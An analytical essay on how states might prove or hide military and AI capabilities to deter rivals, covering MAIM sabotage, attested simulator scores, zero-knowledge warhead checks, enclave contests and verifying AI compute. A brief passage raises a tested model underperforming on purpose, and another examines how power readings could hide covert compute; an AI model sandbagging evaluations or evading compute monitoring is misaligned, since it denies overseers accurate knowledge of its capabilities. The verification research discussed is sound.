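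A high score could invite sabotage on a much larger scale under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 for a race to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. Each great power would watch the others and sabotage any project that threatened to give one state control of such a system, and the fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. They would mainly track chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that needed far less infrastructure than rival American models. Progress may also come too suddenly to detect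 in time, or in many laboratories at once, and spying on a project to monitor it looks much like spying to steal from it.

A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. If one project in 20 were a real bid for dominance, and spies raised the alarm over 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, only about 30 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The pressure to act would still be strong, since each side would know the other might strike first.

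An accused state could use an attested test to show that its model was ordinary. But a low score is weak evidence of innocence, since the model may have underperformed on purpose, and a high score would itself be the reason for sabotage. MAIM's supporters could reply that spies only need to be good enough to make a secret bid risky, and AI Frontiers itself recommends improving the monitoring rather than abandoning the idea. Proofs would help more if inspectors could also account for the chips that ran the tests.

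A and B could also misread a proof in the same way. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, writes that states hope their own weapons will perform well and their enemies' badly, and that their expectations often turn out wrong in battle. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American planners tend to overestimate what new technology, including AI, will do in the short term. Both governments might take 95 per cent as the interceptor's success rate in war. In Fearon's model this shared mistake would not itself cause a war, because a bargain depends on the two sides' estimates being close, even if both are wrong. It would be worse if they read the number differently. If A's president expects to stop 95 per cent of the drones while B's generals expect A to stop 25 per cent, A will refuse to compromise and B will attack. Publishing the breakdown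 by condition, along with the results of live firings, would make such a disagreement less likely.

If A's program failed the strong test and B found out, B's estimate of the chance that the AI works would drop to 11 per cent, and B's chance of winning would rise to 64 per cent. Whether A should take that risk depends on what B would do otherwise. In the worked example B was going to attack anyway, so A could lose little by agreeing to publish the result, and it had a 55 per cent chance of a pass that would prevent the war. If B had instead begun with a 70 per cent belief that A's AI works, B's chance of winning would be 35 per cent and it would hold back without any test. Taking the strong test and publishing the result would then give A a 31 per cent chance of failing, in which case B would attack. Some of those failures would be bad luck, since one good program in ten fails the test.

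A could run the test privately first and publish only a pass. But B would then wonder how many attempts A had made, and if B had good reason to think A had taken the test, it would take silence to mean that A had failed. If B is already holding back from attacking, A does better to refuse the test, as long as B doesn't take the refusal as a bad sign.

Doubt can also protect both sides, as it does with nuclear weapons. If a state attacked 100 nuclear missiles and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 63 per cent of the time, and one might be enough to destroy a city. Some analysts fear that AI will make hidden missiles much easier to find. Edward Geist, as summarised by Lonergan, thinks AI may instead help states deceive each other, acting as a "fog of war machine" that leaves attackers unsure of success. Lonergan thinks deterrence fails more often when states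 lack information, so knowing more about a rival should usually help. Both can be right, because doubt deters an attacker that needs near-certainty, while B in the worked example attacked at 45 per cent. A state should be especially slow to prove that its software can find a rival's nuclear launchers. A rival that believed the proof might put its missiles on alert so that it could fire them before they were destroyed.

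## Can a state prove a capability without showing how to defeat it?

Suppose A decides to prove how good its interceptors are. B's leaders will study the result to judge whether to attack, and B's engineers will study it for ways to beat the interceptors. The engineers would learn little from the total of 950, but a breakdown by condition would show them that the program succeeds only 38 per cent of the time under jamming.

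### Advantages that depend on secrecy

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, work only while the enemy does not know their details. If A's engineers find a fault in the software of B's radars, for example, A can exploit it only until B finds out and repairs it. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. It hasn't told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. Announcing the machine would not have weakened it, but revealing a clandestine capability can. If a state keeps quiet about such a capability, its rival will be overconfident. If it makes a claim without details, the rival may not believe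 it. If it demonstrates the capability, the rival may repair the fault it exploits, and then the capability no longer works or deters.

Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states would keep these advantages secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), they argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can sometimes gain by revealing one. Two things should guide the choice:

- Uniqueness: whether the state has other ways to do the same job. Losing one tool out of a dozen costs little.
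- Responsiveness: how quickly and cheaply the rival could develop a countermeasure.

A state should hide an advantage that it can't replace and that its rival could counter in weeks. Revealing an advantage is safer the more easily the state could replace it and the longer its rival would need to counter it.

Green and Long give two examples from the early 1980s, one of a capability kept secret and one of a capability revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING aimed to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States did not reveal it, apparently because the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses it targeted. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the United States published intercepted Soviet air defence radio messages, which showed that Moscow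 had lied about how the airliner came down. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says he thinks revealing a secret is most useful in peacetime, when a state can turn the impression it makes into a lasting gain. A rival that backs down in a crisis can fix the fault and reopen the dispute two years later. If A did reveal a secret during a crisis over the province, it would want B to sign a border treaty before B's engineers caught up.

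### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main evidence comes from the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The US Navy was very good at this in the 1960s, and the tracking gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that it could hardly get in any other way. American officials guarded the secret closely because they expected the Soviets to fix the problem if they learned of it, for example by making their submarines quieter.

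John Walker, who served in the US Navy and spied for Moscow, revealed that the United States could track Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union then built missiles with a much longer range, so its submarines no longer had to approach the American coast and could stay near home, where Soviet aircraft and surface ships protected them. The United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

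In the 1980s American admirals discussed the Navy's renewed success much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. By then they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines, even if they knew why they needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and convince them it was too high to climb.

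Both periods fit the theory, but they come from a single rivalry, and other things changed between them. The Reagan administration was more willing to confront Moscow in public, regardless of submarine technology. The Soviet Union also deployed its first truly quiet nuclear submarines in the mid-1980s, so the admirals may have been too confident. And Walker's information may have influenced Soviet planners more than anything the admirals told Congress.

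A can apply the same two variables to facts about its interceptor. If A proves that the interceptor can catch a drone flying at 300 km/h, B has to design and build a faster drone to evade it. If A proves that the program depends on a radio link, B needs only a transmitter to jam it. A would also risk less by revealing either fact if it had guns and fighter aircraft that could stop B's drones.

### The objections

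The two variables describe how one rival would respond, but a disclosure can reach many states. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. Outsiders can check the signature on an attested score, so B could pass the score to a third state, which would have good reason to believe it and might build similar interceptors or share countermeasures with B. A could reduce this risk with a proof that convinces only B, though B could still use what it learned. Cryptographers have designed such proofs, in which the recipient could have forged the same evidence and so can't use it to persuade anyone else.

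The naval strategist James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal a capability while concealing how it works. For example, it could convince others that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. An attested score suits this approach well, since A can prove how often its program succeeds without showing B the program.

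Holmes also recalls Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck in plain view, while American ships stored their missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. A's software is at an even greater disadvantage because there is nothing to see.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes argues that a force that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions is likely to use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made little difference in the war against Prussia in 1870. But outsiders are most likely to see a weapon during practice, so if A's crews train properly with their interceptors, B's spies may learn some of what A leaves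 out of its attested results.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Mahnken describes how the United States gradually revealed its stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Soviet analysts could read about the research in the American press from 1975. In August 1980 Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology, partly to answer criticism of the cancellation of the B-1 bomber. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until November 1988.

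For years the Soviets knew that stealth was real without knowing enough to defeat it. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently contributed to this by feeding them false details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that they had a system to counter it. Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service, and American strategists welcomed this because it left less money for offensive weapons. B's engineers would learn even less about how A's interceptor works from an attested total, and A wouldn't have to deceive them.

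An enemy can find a weapon's weaknesses by fighting against it, even without having seen its design. The F-117's design was secret, but in 1999 Serbian forces shot one down with an old type of missile. Mahnken attributes this to luck, adaptation to American tactics and poor planning by overconfident US forces.

The United States, by contrast, developed the B-1 openly. It could do so because the bomber's main strength, flying low under Soviet radar, was expensive to counter. The Soviet Union already spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence, and American planners expected the new bomber to make it spend more. Soviet engineers knew roughly what the B-1 could do, but they needed new radars, interceptors and missiles to stop it.

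A demonstration can also be a bluff. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a ballistic missile warhead with an interceptor. By Mahnken's account, the test's directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed too widely for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosive but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. Mahnken thinks a state can sometimes gain by hinting at weapons that don't exist, but the Pentagon gave up this deception partly because discovery would have damaged its reputation. If a state's rivals got used to seeing attested results, it would find it harder to bluff without them.

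Mahnken's criteria for revealing a weapon overlap with Green and Long's, but they also include how quickly the state could take the next step after its rival responds. If A can update its program in ten days, it can risk revealing more than a state that needs six months.

### How openness can weaken a state

A state can also give away weaknesses when it tries to reassure a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although such agreements would save both sides money. In their model, inspections must be thorough enough to catch cheating, but they mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

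Iraq faced this problem before the 2003 war. It no longer had weapons of mass destruction, and full inspections could have shown this. But the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Inspectors needed to reach its staff and enter his palaces, the same access a plotter would have wanted. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and many American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

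Britain's fear in the early 1930s was closer to A's. It resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would have shown how little equipment it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that France would stop relying on the promise. Britain's secret was its weakness, so no inspector could have confirmed how strong it was without discovering the secret.

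The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided the problem. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, but gave up the demand when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. They settled on continuous monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided that the remaining risk was small enough.

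This theory concerns states that promise not to build weapons, whereas A wants to show that its weapons work well. A still faces the same two requirements. It must give B enough detail to believe the interceptors work, but not enough to defeat them.

### Better monitoring, more fear of spying

Advanced AI makes the trade-off harder, according to Daley, who considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any AI training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing. New instruments would help each side check the other's declarations, but each would also worry more about what else the other could learn from the data. A series of very brief reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records, they might show how quickly a country could expand its military AI. The inspected state also has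 to consider what better software might extract from the same records years later.

A state that fears spying releases less data, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which makes the fear of spying worse. A better instrument can therefore leave the two sides further from an agreement. Daley is warning about a treaty that doesn't exist, so there is no record to test the argument against, but Iraq and its inspectors behaved much as Daley describes.

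As a partial remedy, Daley proposes a design rule called filterability. A verification system should separate the fact the inspector needs from everything else the inspector could learn. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to trust the inspectors to ignore the rest. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this extra information in six small verification tasks, but Daley notes that this doesn't show the rule can work against a hostile state.

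An attested test in a secure enclave comes close to being filterable. A and B both check the software beforehand, which releases only the statement they agreed on. B's engineers can't look around the rest of A's program, as an inspector might in a factory. But A and B still have to decide what the statement should contain.

### What A's score gives away

B cannot tell from A's score of 950 whether the program is steady, succeeding 95 per cent of the time in every condition, or uneven, with a weakness to jamming. A breakdown by condition would settle this. If the program is steady, A loses almost nothing by publishing the breakdown, because B's engineers would find no weak condition to exploit. If it is uneven, publishing the breakdown would convince B that the interceptors are excellent in clear conditions, but it would also show B that it should buy jammers.

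The damage depends on how many countermeasures B could try. Suppose there are ten, B can prepare only one, and A's program succeeds 98 per cent of the time against nine of them and 38 per cent against jamming. If B picked at random, A's average success rate would be 92 per cent. If B knew the success rate against each countermeasure, it would pick jamming, and A's rate would fall to 38 per cent. If B could easily prepare all ten, it would find the weakness soon after the war began, so A would lose much less by revealing it now.

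Withholding the breakdown is not a complete defence, because B can learn a lot from several totals. Suppose A proves a second score on a new version of the test, in which half of the 1,000 engagements include jamming, and gets 680. Let x be the success rate without jamming and y the rate with it. B then has two equations:

0.95x + 0.05y = 0.95

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.68

The solution is x = 0.98 and y = 0.38. Chance variation in the two tests would give B's estimate of y a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough to justify buying jammers. In general, a state that wants the success rates in ten conditions needs ten totals from ten suitably different mixtures. Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't prevent this, because B could work out the breakdown from the scores even if each proof hid everything else.

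Reporting only a pass or fail slows B down. If a pass means 900 or better, A's program should pass as long as jamming affects no more than about 13 per cent of the engagements. B could find that limit to within about one percentage point with seven tests, each halving the remaining range, although it would need more engagements than usual to be sure of results close to the limit. If the program did nearly as well without jamming as B expected, B could then estimate how badly it did with jamming.

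B could learn even more if it could write its own engagements and see the result of each one. It could then practice against A's system, much as the Go researchers trained their attacker against a copy of KataGo. A should therefore fix the mixture of conditions before the first test and limit the number of tests. But B has good reasons to ask for more tests, since A's updates make old scores obsolete and a wider range of tests makes A's claim more convincing.

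B can also tell from the dates of the program's fingerprints how often A updates it. If A's score suddenly falls and a new fingerprint appears three weeks later, B learns roughly how long A needs to repair a fault.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to convince them that the objects it hands over are real warheads without revealing how they work. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that would reveal only whether an object matches a template. The template is a warhead that the inspectors have good reason to think is genuine, for example because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

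The inspectors send neutrons through the object and count how many reach detectors on the other side. Thick or dense parts block more of them, so the counts would amount to a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner loads the detectors with marks beforehand, in private. At each point it adds just enough to bring the total for a genuine warhead to the same number. The figures here are invented:

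| Detector | Neutrons through a real warhead | Marks the owner adds | Total for a real warhead | Neutrons through a fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,250 |

The inspectors see only the totals. With a real warhead, every detector reads about 1,000 and the picture is blank. The fake stands out at the first and third detectors.

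The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit a fake, the inspectors will put that set behind the template half the time, and the totals will be wrong. After ten rounds, a cheating owner has about one chance in 1,000 of going undetected.

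The random variation in the counts could also reveal information about the warhead. Neutron counts vary from one measurement to the next by roughly the square root of their average, which is about 17 for a count of 300 and 25 for a count of 620. If the owner always added exactly 700 marks, inspectors could repeat the measurement and work out the 300 from how much the totals varied. The owner therefore randomly varies the number it adds, so that every total varies by about 32 whatever the warhead's design.

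Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea with calculations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston built a working version and used it to tell apart simple arrangements of metal cubes. Inspectors still need a genuine template, and the test does not show them whether the warhead would explode.

### When the weakness is part of the claim

The warhead method works because inspectors need to know only that two objects are the same, which they can check without learning what is inside either. B can also check a score without the program's parameters, so A can protect its program in the same way.

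B needs to know how A's interceptors would do against B's best attack, which is what A wants to hide. If A proves that its program succeeds 38 per cent of the time under jamming, anyone who believes the proof also learns that jamming works, however good the cryptography is.

A could reveal less by proving only the lowest success rate across the ten countermeasures, and not which one causes it. B would learn that one of them cuts the rate to 38 per cent, but not that it is jamming. This would give A little protection, because B would probably try jamming first and, if that failed, would have a strong reason to keep looking. A worst case of 38 per cent would also do little to deter B. A state whose worst result was 90 per cent would have less to hide, and proving that figure would be a much stronger deterrent.

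A could instead repair the weakness and then publish the full breakdown for the repaired program, as software companies often do with security faults. B would see that jamming no longer works. But the repair might be incomplete, as KataGo's developers found with the ring attack. If B had kept A's old scores, it would know where to start looking for a variation of the attack.

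## What could a state prove that would deter a rival?

State A could show B much more than a simulator score. It could invite B's officers to watch an exercise, open its warehouses, release signed records from a war, or prove that hackers can't crash its command network. Four questions help to compare these options:

1. Link to war: how much more probable is the evidence if A's defence would hold than if it would collapse? This is a likelihood ratio for the whole war instead of for one program.
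2. Response: does the evidence still count after B changes its equipment or tactics?
3. Staging: what would it take to produce, and what must the two states agree on first?
4. Exposure: what does B learn that would help it attack?

Some of the candidates already exist, some are published proposals, and others extend known methods in ways that nobody seems to have published.

### Tests that the rival writes

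Suppose B alone writes a hidden test, an enclave runs A's program on it, and only B sees the result. A has less reason to fear unfair engagements, because they would mainly mislead B. B can include the attack it plans, with its own flight paths and jamming, so the result bears directly on its decision whether to attack.

B could also use such a test to search for weaknesses in A's program, so A should let the enclave release only a pass or a fail, once for each version of the program. B can still learn a lot from that result. If B enters 100 engagements and sets the pass mark at 85, a program that stops 95 per cent of such attacks will pass almost every time, while one that stops 70 per cent will pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

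B takes a risk too, since anyone who broke into the enclave could read its war plan. B could hide the real plan among nine decoys, but it would then need ten results instead of one, and A would reveal more.

Civilian evaluators already work in roughly this way. Singapore's AI safety institute, for example, brought its own private prompts to the test of Google's Gemini model. No state has publicly tested a weapon this way. The main limit is the simulator. B's flight paths would be real, but the weather and camera images would still be simulated, and the test would cover only one of the six steps in an interception. B could enter countermeasures that its engineers are still developing, which A's own testers could only guess at, but not ones that it hasn't thought of.

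### A contest inside an enclave

B may care more about how A's program would perform against the AI that steers B's own drones than about a list of engagements. Both programs are secret. Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of this problem since 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which is richer without revealing their wealth.

One solution turns the comparison into a search for a match. Suppose the first millionaire has 5 million and the second has 4 million, which are 101 and 100 in binary:

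- The first lists every beginning of 101 that ends in a 1. These are "1" and "101".
- The second takes each 0 in 100, changes it to a 1 and drops whatever follows. This gives "11" and "101".
- The first millionaire is richer exactly when the two lists share an entry, because at some digit the richer one has a 1 where the other has a 0, and all the digits before it agree. Here both lists contain "101".
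- To find the match without showing the lists, each millionaire scrambles the entries of both lists with a secret key. The scrambling gives the same result in either order, so equal entries stay equal, but neither person can undo the other's scrambling. Shuffling the lists and adding dummy entries hides which entry matched.

The method needs honest inputs, because either millionaire could lie about the money. If A and B each had an attested score on the same test, they could use the method to learn only whose score was higher. But the program with the higher score could still lose the fight. In DARPA's simulated dogfights, two programs each beat a human expert 5–0, but one beat the other 16–4. The Go program KataGo lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat. To find out which program would win, the two therefore have to fight each other, and an enclave could run the fights and release only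 the outcome.

Researchers have designed parts of such a system. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes an enclave shared by parties who distrust each other, on a computer that none of them has to trust. The parties negotiate a document that sets out what the enclave may do, lock it in place, and check an attestation that the enclave is enforcing it. *Cove* combines attested computations into longer procedures with several parties, including "bilateral capability verification", in which two parties check each other's capabilities. For A and B, one stage might check that both programs respect a computing limit, the next might run the fights, and the last might compare the number of wins with a threshold. *Cove* has so far been run from start to finish only on a confidential benchmark, using Intel's enclave on a rented cloud service, so the contest remains a proposal.

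The hardware would probably be adequate for interceptors. Current GPU enclaves suit tasks that fit on a single GPU, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a program that flies in a small drone should fit easily. A contest between two AI planners running whole campaigns might not fit. On the question of who makes the chip, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, which would lock the machine if their outputs differed. Neither government could then forge a result alone. Both would still have to trust the casing around the processors, and putting one bloc's casing inside the other's might make that possible.

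Agreeing on a simulator would be harder than building the enclave. Suppose A's interceptor needs 90 seconds from the moment the radar detects a drone, and B's drone flies at 50 metres per second. If the radar detects the drone at 8 kilometres, A has 160 seconds, which is enough. At 4 kilometres it has only 80 seconds and always fails. The detection range could therefore decide every fight, whatever the two programs do. It depends on the strength of A's radar, which A keeps secret, and on how well B's drone reflects radar, which B keeps secret.

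Each side could enter its own secret into the enclave, but A would be tempted to exaggerate its radar, and no attestation could show that the figure was true. B could instead enter its spies' estimate of A's radar and be the only one to see the result. B would then learn what its own model of the war predicts, which may be useful but is less than a contest seems to offer. B might also protect its best program by entering a weaker one, and because B would know this, it could discount a victory by A.

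### Trials and exercises with real equipment

The two states could avoid arguing about a simulator by flying real drones. Suppose B brings 40 of its attack drones to a range in a neutral country and picks crews at random from a list of A's units. The crews try to stop the drones with their ordinary radars, radios and interceptors. If they destroy 11, the usual 95 per cent interval for A's true share runs from about 16 to 43 per cent. This is much wider than the interval around the 950, but the trial covers all six steps. The result would also keep B's generals from believing that A can stop 95 per cent of their drones.

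A would want to avoid that result, so it would offer the trial only if it expected to do well. B could therefore treat the offer itself as some evidence that A's defence is good, since a state with a poor defence would have reason not to make it.

States have long tested their forces against rivals' weapons, but in secret. In the 1980s a US Air Force squadron in Nevada flew Soviet-built MiG fighters against American pilots, and the government acknowledged it only in 2006. The flights taught American crews a great deal but can't have done much to deter the Soviet Union, which never received the results. Holding a trial in front of the rival is an extrapolation from such tests, and it would reveal both sides' secrets. A's radar would record how B's drone reflects its signal, while B's officers would time A's interceptors. B would probably send an older model, which would make the trial weaker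 evidence about the drones it plans to use.

Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for Europe, the participating states agreed to invite foreign observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus said their 2017 Zapad exercise involved 12,700, but several Western governments thought the real number was far higher. The rules aim to assure neighbours that an exercise isn't cover for an invasion, so observers don't grade the troops.

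B would learn most from an exercise in which the side playing the enemy can win. The regiment that opposed American troops at Project Convergence in July 2026 chose its own tactics, and visiting reporters soon noticed the equipment's faults. A could go further and let B's officers write the opposing side's orders. The scripted Russian exercises that impressed analysts before 2022 mostly showed how well troops could carry out a plan set in advance.

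Exercises reveal more than enclaves do. Both sides can inspect a piece of code down to the byte before it runs, as Lawfare points out, but they cannot check a human inspector that thoroughly. B's officers would leave knowing how A's crews hide and what confuses them.

### Records from real wars

Combat tests everything at once, including the enemy's attempts to adapt, so a combat record is the strongest evidence of how a state would perform in war. It can deter a rival only if the rival believes it.

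Some cameras already digitally sign their pictures. A signature can show that a file came from a particular camera and hasn't changed since, but not that the scene was real. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its picture-signing service after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it hadn't taken. A could also film a staged interception with a genuine camera.

A would find it even easier to leave out its failures. To show that it hasn't, A could publish a fingerprint of the serial numbers of all its interceptors before the war, and afterwards account for each one with either a signed flight log or the unused interceptor. Suppose 200 are gone and A produces 150 logs, of which 120 record a hit. A would like to claim a hit rate of 80 per cent, but B can see that 50 logs are missing. B should therefore put the true rate between 60 per cent, if all 50 of those interceptors missed,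 and 85 per cent, if they all hit.

Such a record is hypothetical, but the data for one already exist. Ukrainian drone units upload videos of their strikes, and staff check them before awarding points that the units can exchange for equipment. Ukraine designed this system to reward its units, and a rival would have no reason to accept the results as they stand. A rival that fought Ukraine in that war could at least compare the claims with its own losses.

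If A has been at peace, it could point to a war that another state fought with the same interceptor against the same type of drone. This would be good evidence about the airframe, the guidance program and the warhead, but weak evidence about A's crews, who wouldn't have had the practice that the other state's crews got.

Combat records go out of date as well, as Ukraine's did when Russia began launching jet-powered drones in large numbers. But a record that covers the following weeks also shows how quickly the defence recovered, which B can't learn from a single test. A would have to be careful about which details it released, since a log of every miss would show B the conditions in which A's interceptors miss. An enclave could process the logs and release only the totals.

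### Stocks and factories

B also needs to know how many interceptors A has, since in the earlier example 4,000 mediocre ones stopped far more drones than 500 excellent ones.

A state that wants to deter a rival can prove its numbers more easily than a state under an arms control treaty can. Under a treaty, a state must show that it has no more than a certain number of weapons, so inspectors have to search the whole country for hidden ones. A only has to show that it has at least 4,000 interceptors, which it can do by presenting them for inspection. It might line up 40 sealed containers that should hold 100 interceptors each and let B's officers open ten at random. If A had filled only 30 of the 40, the chance that all ten were full would be less than 4 per cent.

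This scheme for interceptors is an extrapolation, but a similar one worked for nuclear missiles. Under the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, either side could ask the other to park the mobile missile launchers from a chosen base in the open, up to seven times a year, so that satellites could count them. The launchers could then move again, so the count didn't reveal where they would hide in a war.

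Factories are easier to see than drones and may matter more. In the earlier campaign, A ran out of interceptors on the eighth night because its crews launched them faster than its factory made them. If A could show that it produces the 84 interceptors a day that its crews launch, B could no longer plan to exhaust A's supply in a week. B would have to bomb the factories instead, and A might be able to show that it has several.

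States could count AI chips too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms, because chips are physical. Satellite images and other intelligence can also show roughly what a rival is investing in computing and electrical power, without its cooperation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the computing that a state declares and checking that it isn't hiding more. They describe six ways to do this, from security features in the chips to programmes for whistleblowers, and warn that a state could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based ones until the technology improves. Hidden computing is much less of a problem if A is trying to impress B, because A wants B to find all its chips.

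Electricity use gives a rough check on how much computing a facility does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work a facility could do without its power readings revealing it. An inspector can rerun the declared work on similar chips to estimate how much energy it should take, but the estimate is accurate only to within a few per cent, because energy use also depends on firmware and cooling. In a facility with 100,000 chips, an error of 3 per cent could hide the work of 3,000 chips. An error of that size could ruin a treaty but would hardly matter to a state proving that it has a lot of chips.

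B would still have to work out what the chips mean for a war. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not address the policy concern behind it. The same is true of a count of chips, since A might use them to update the interceptors every week or to run chatbots.

A more serious weakness of counts is that they don't show how well an army will use its equipment, which misled forecasters in 1991 and 2022. A new generation of drones can also make a stock obsolete, as Russia's jet-powered drones threatened to do to Ukraine's slower interceptors. But B would need years to build enough new drones, compared with only weeks to change its jamming.

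### Forces that can strike back

Everything so far would help to persuade B that its attack would fail. A could instead prove that it would still be able to hurt B after an attack. Suppose A has 60 long-range missiles, each on a truck that keeps moving. If B has a 70 per cent chance of finding each truck and destroys 80 per cent of those it finds, about 26 missiles survive. If better AI raises the chance of finding each truck to 95 per cent, about 14 survive, but 14 missiles aimed at power stations may deter B as well as 26 would.

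Few other capabilities that A could prove would hold up as well as its ability to retaliate once B responds. A's defence gets worse with every drone that gets through, whereas its retaliation works as long as enough missiles survive to cause damage that B won't accept. The calculation assumes that B has to find each truck separately. If B broke into the network to which the trucks report their positions, its chance of finding them all could stay at 80 per cent.

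Open displays like those under START can establish how many missiles A has. It's harder to prove that B couldn't find them. A might publish an encrypted record of each missile truck's position every day, then reveal a few records two months later so that B could check whether its satellites had spotted those trucks at the time. This is an extrapolation, and it may be a bad idea because it would give B examples for training its software to recognize well-hidden trucks. Nuclear powers have usually relied instead on a general understanding that submarines are hard to find.

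B must also believe that A would fire. It might doubt that A would bomb B's power stations over one province if B could bomb A's in return. Proof that the missiles would survive would not reduce that doubt.

### Proofs that cover every input

A test score always comes from a sample. If one message in a million would crash A's command network, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen messages would miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time. B's hackers would search for such a message deliberately, and they need to find only one.

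A machine-checked proof covers every input to a program. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a logical argument that the code always meets it, and a small, separate program checks each step. Until recently this took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that the AI model Claude could do such work for 123 open-source libraries.

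Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications for 239 entry points, and a tool called Rocq checked the resulting proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Each proof shows that the compiled program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

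A could use the same method on the software that passes radar data to its launch crews. B may hope to break into that link on the first night, which would cut the share of drones that A destroys from 27 per cent to zero. A proof would rule out one common way of breaking in. Unlike a simulator score, it would cover every message within the stated limits, including those B's hackers have not yet invented.

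The October proofs, however, apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover stolen passwords, bribed officers or a bomb on the radio mast. They also show only that a program meets its specification, and as Metz notes in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in real use. A proof could have caught the clock error that disabled the Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 if the specification had required the clock to stay accurate for a month. But the designers expected the system to run for a few hours, so they would probably have specified a few hours.

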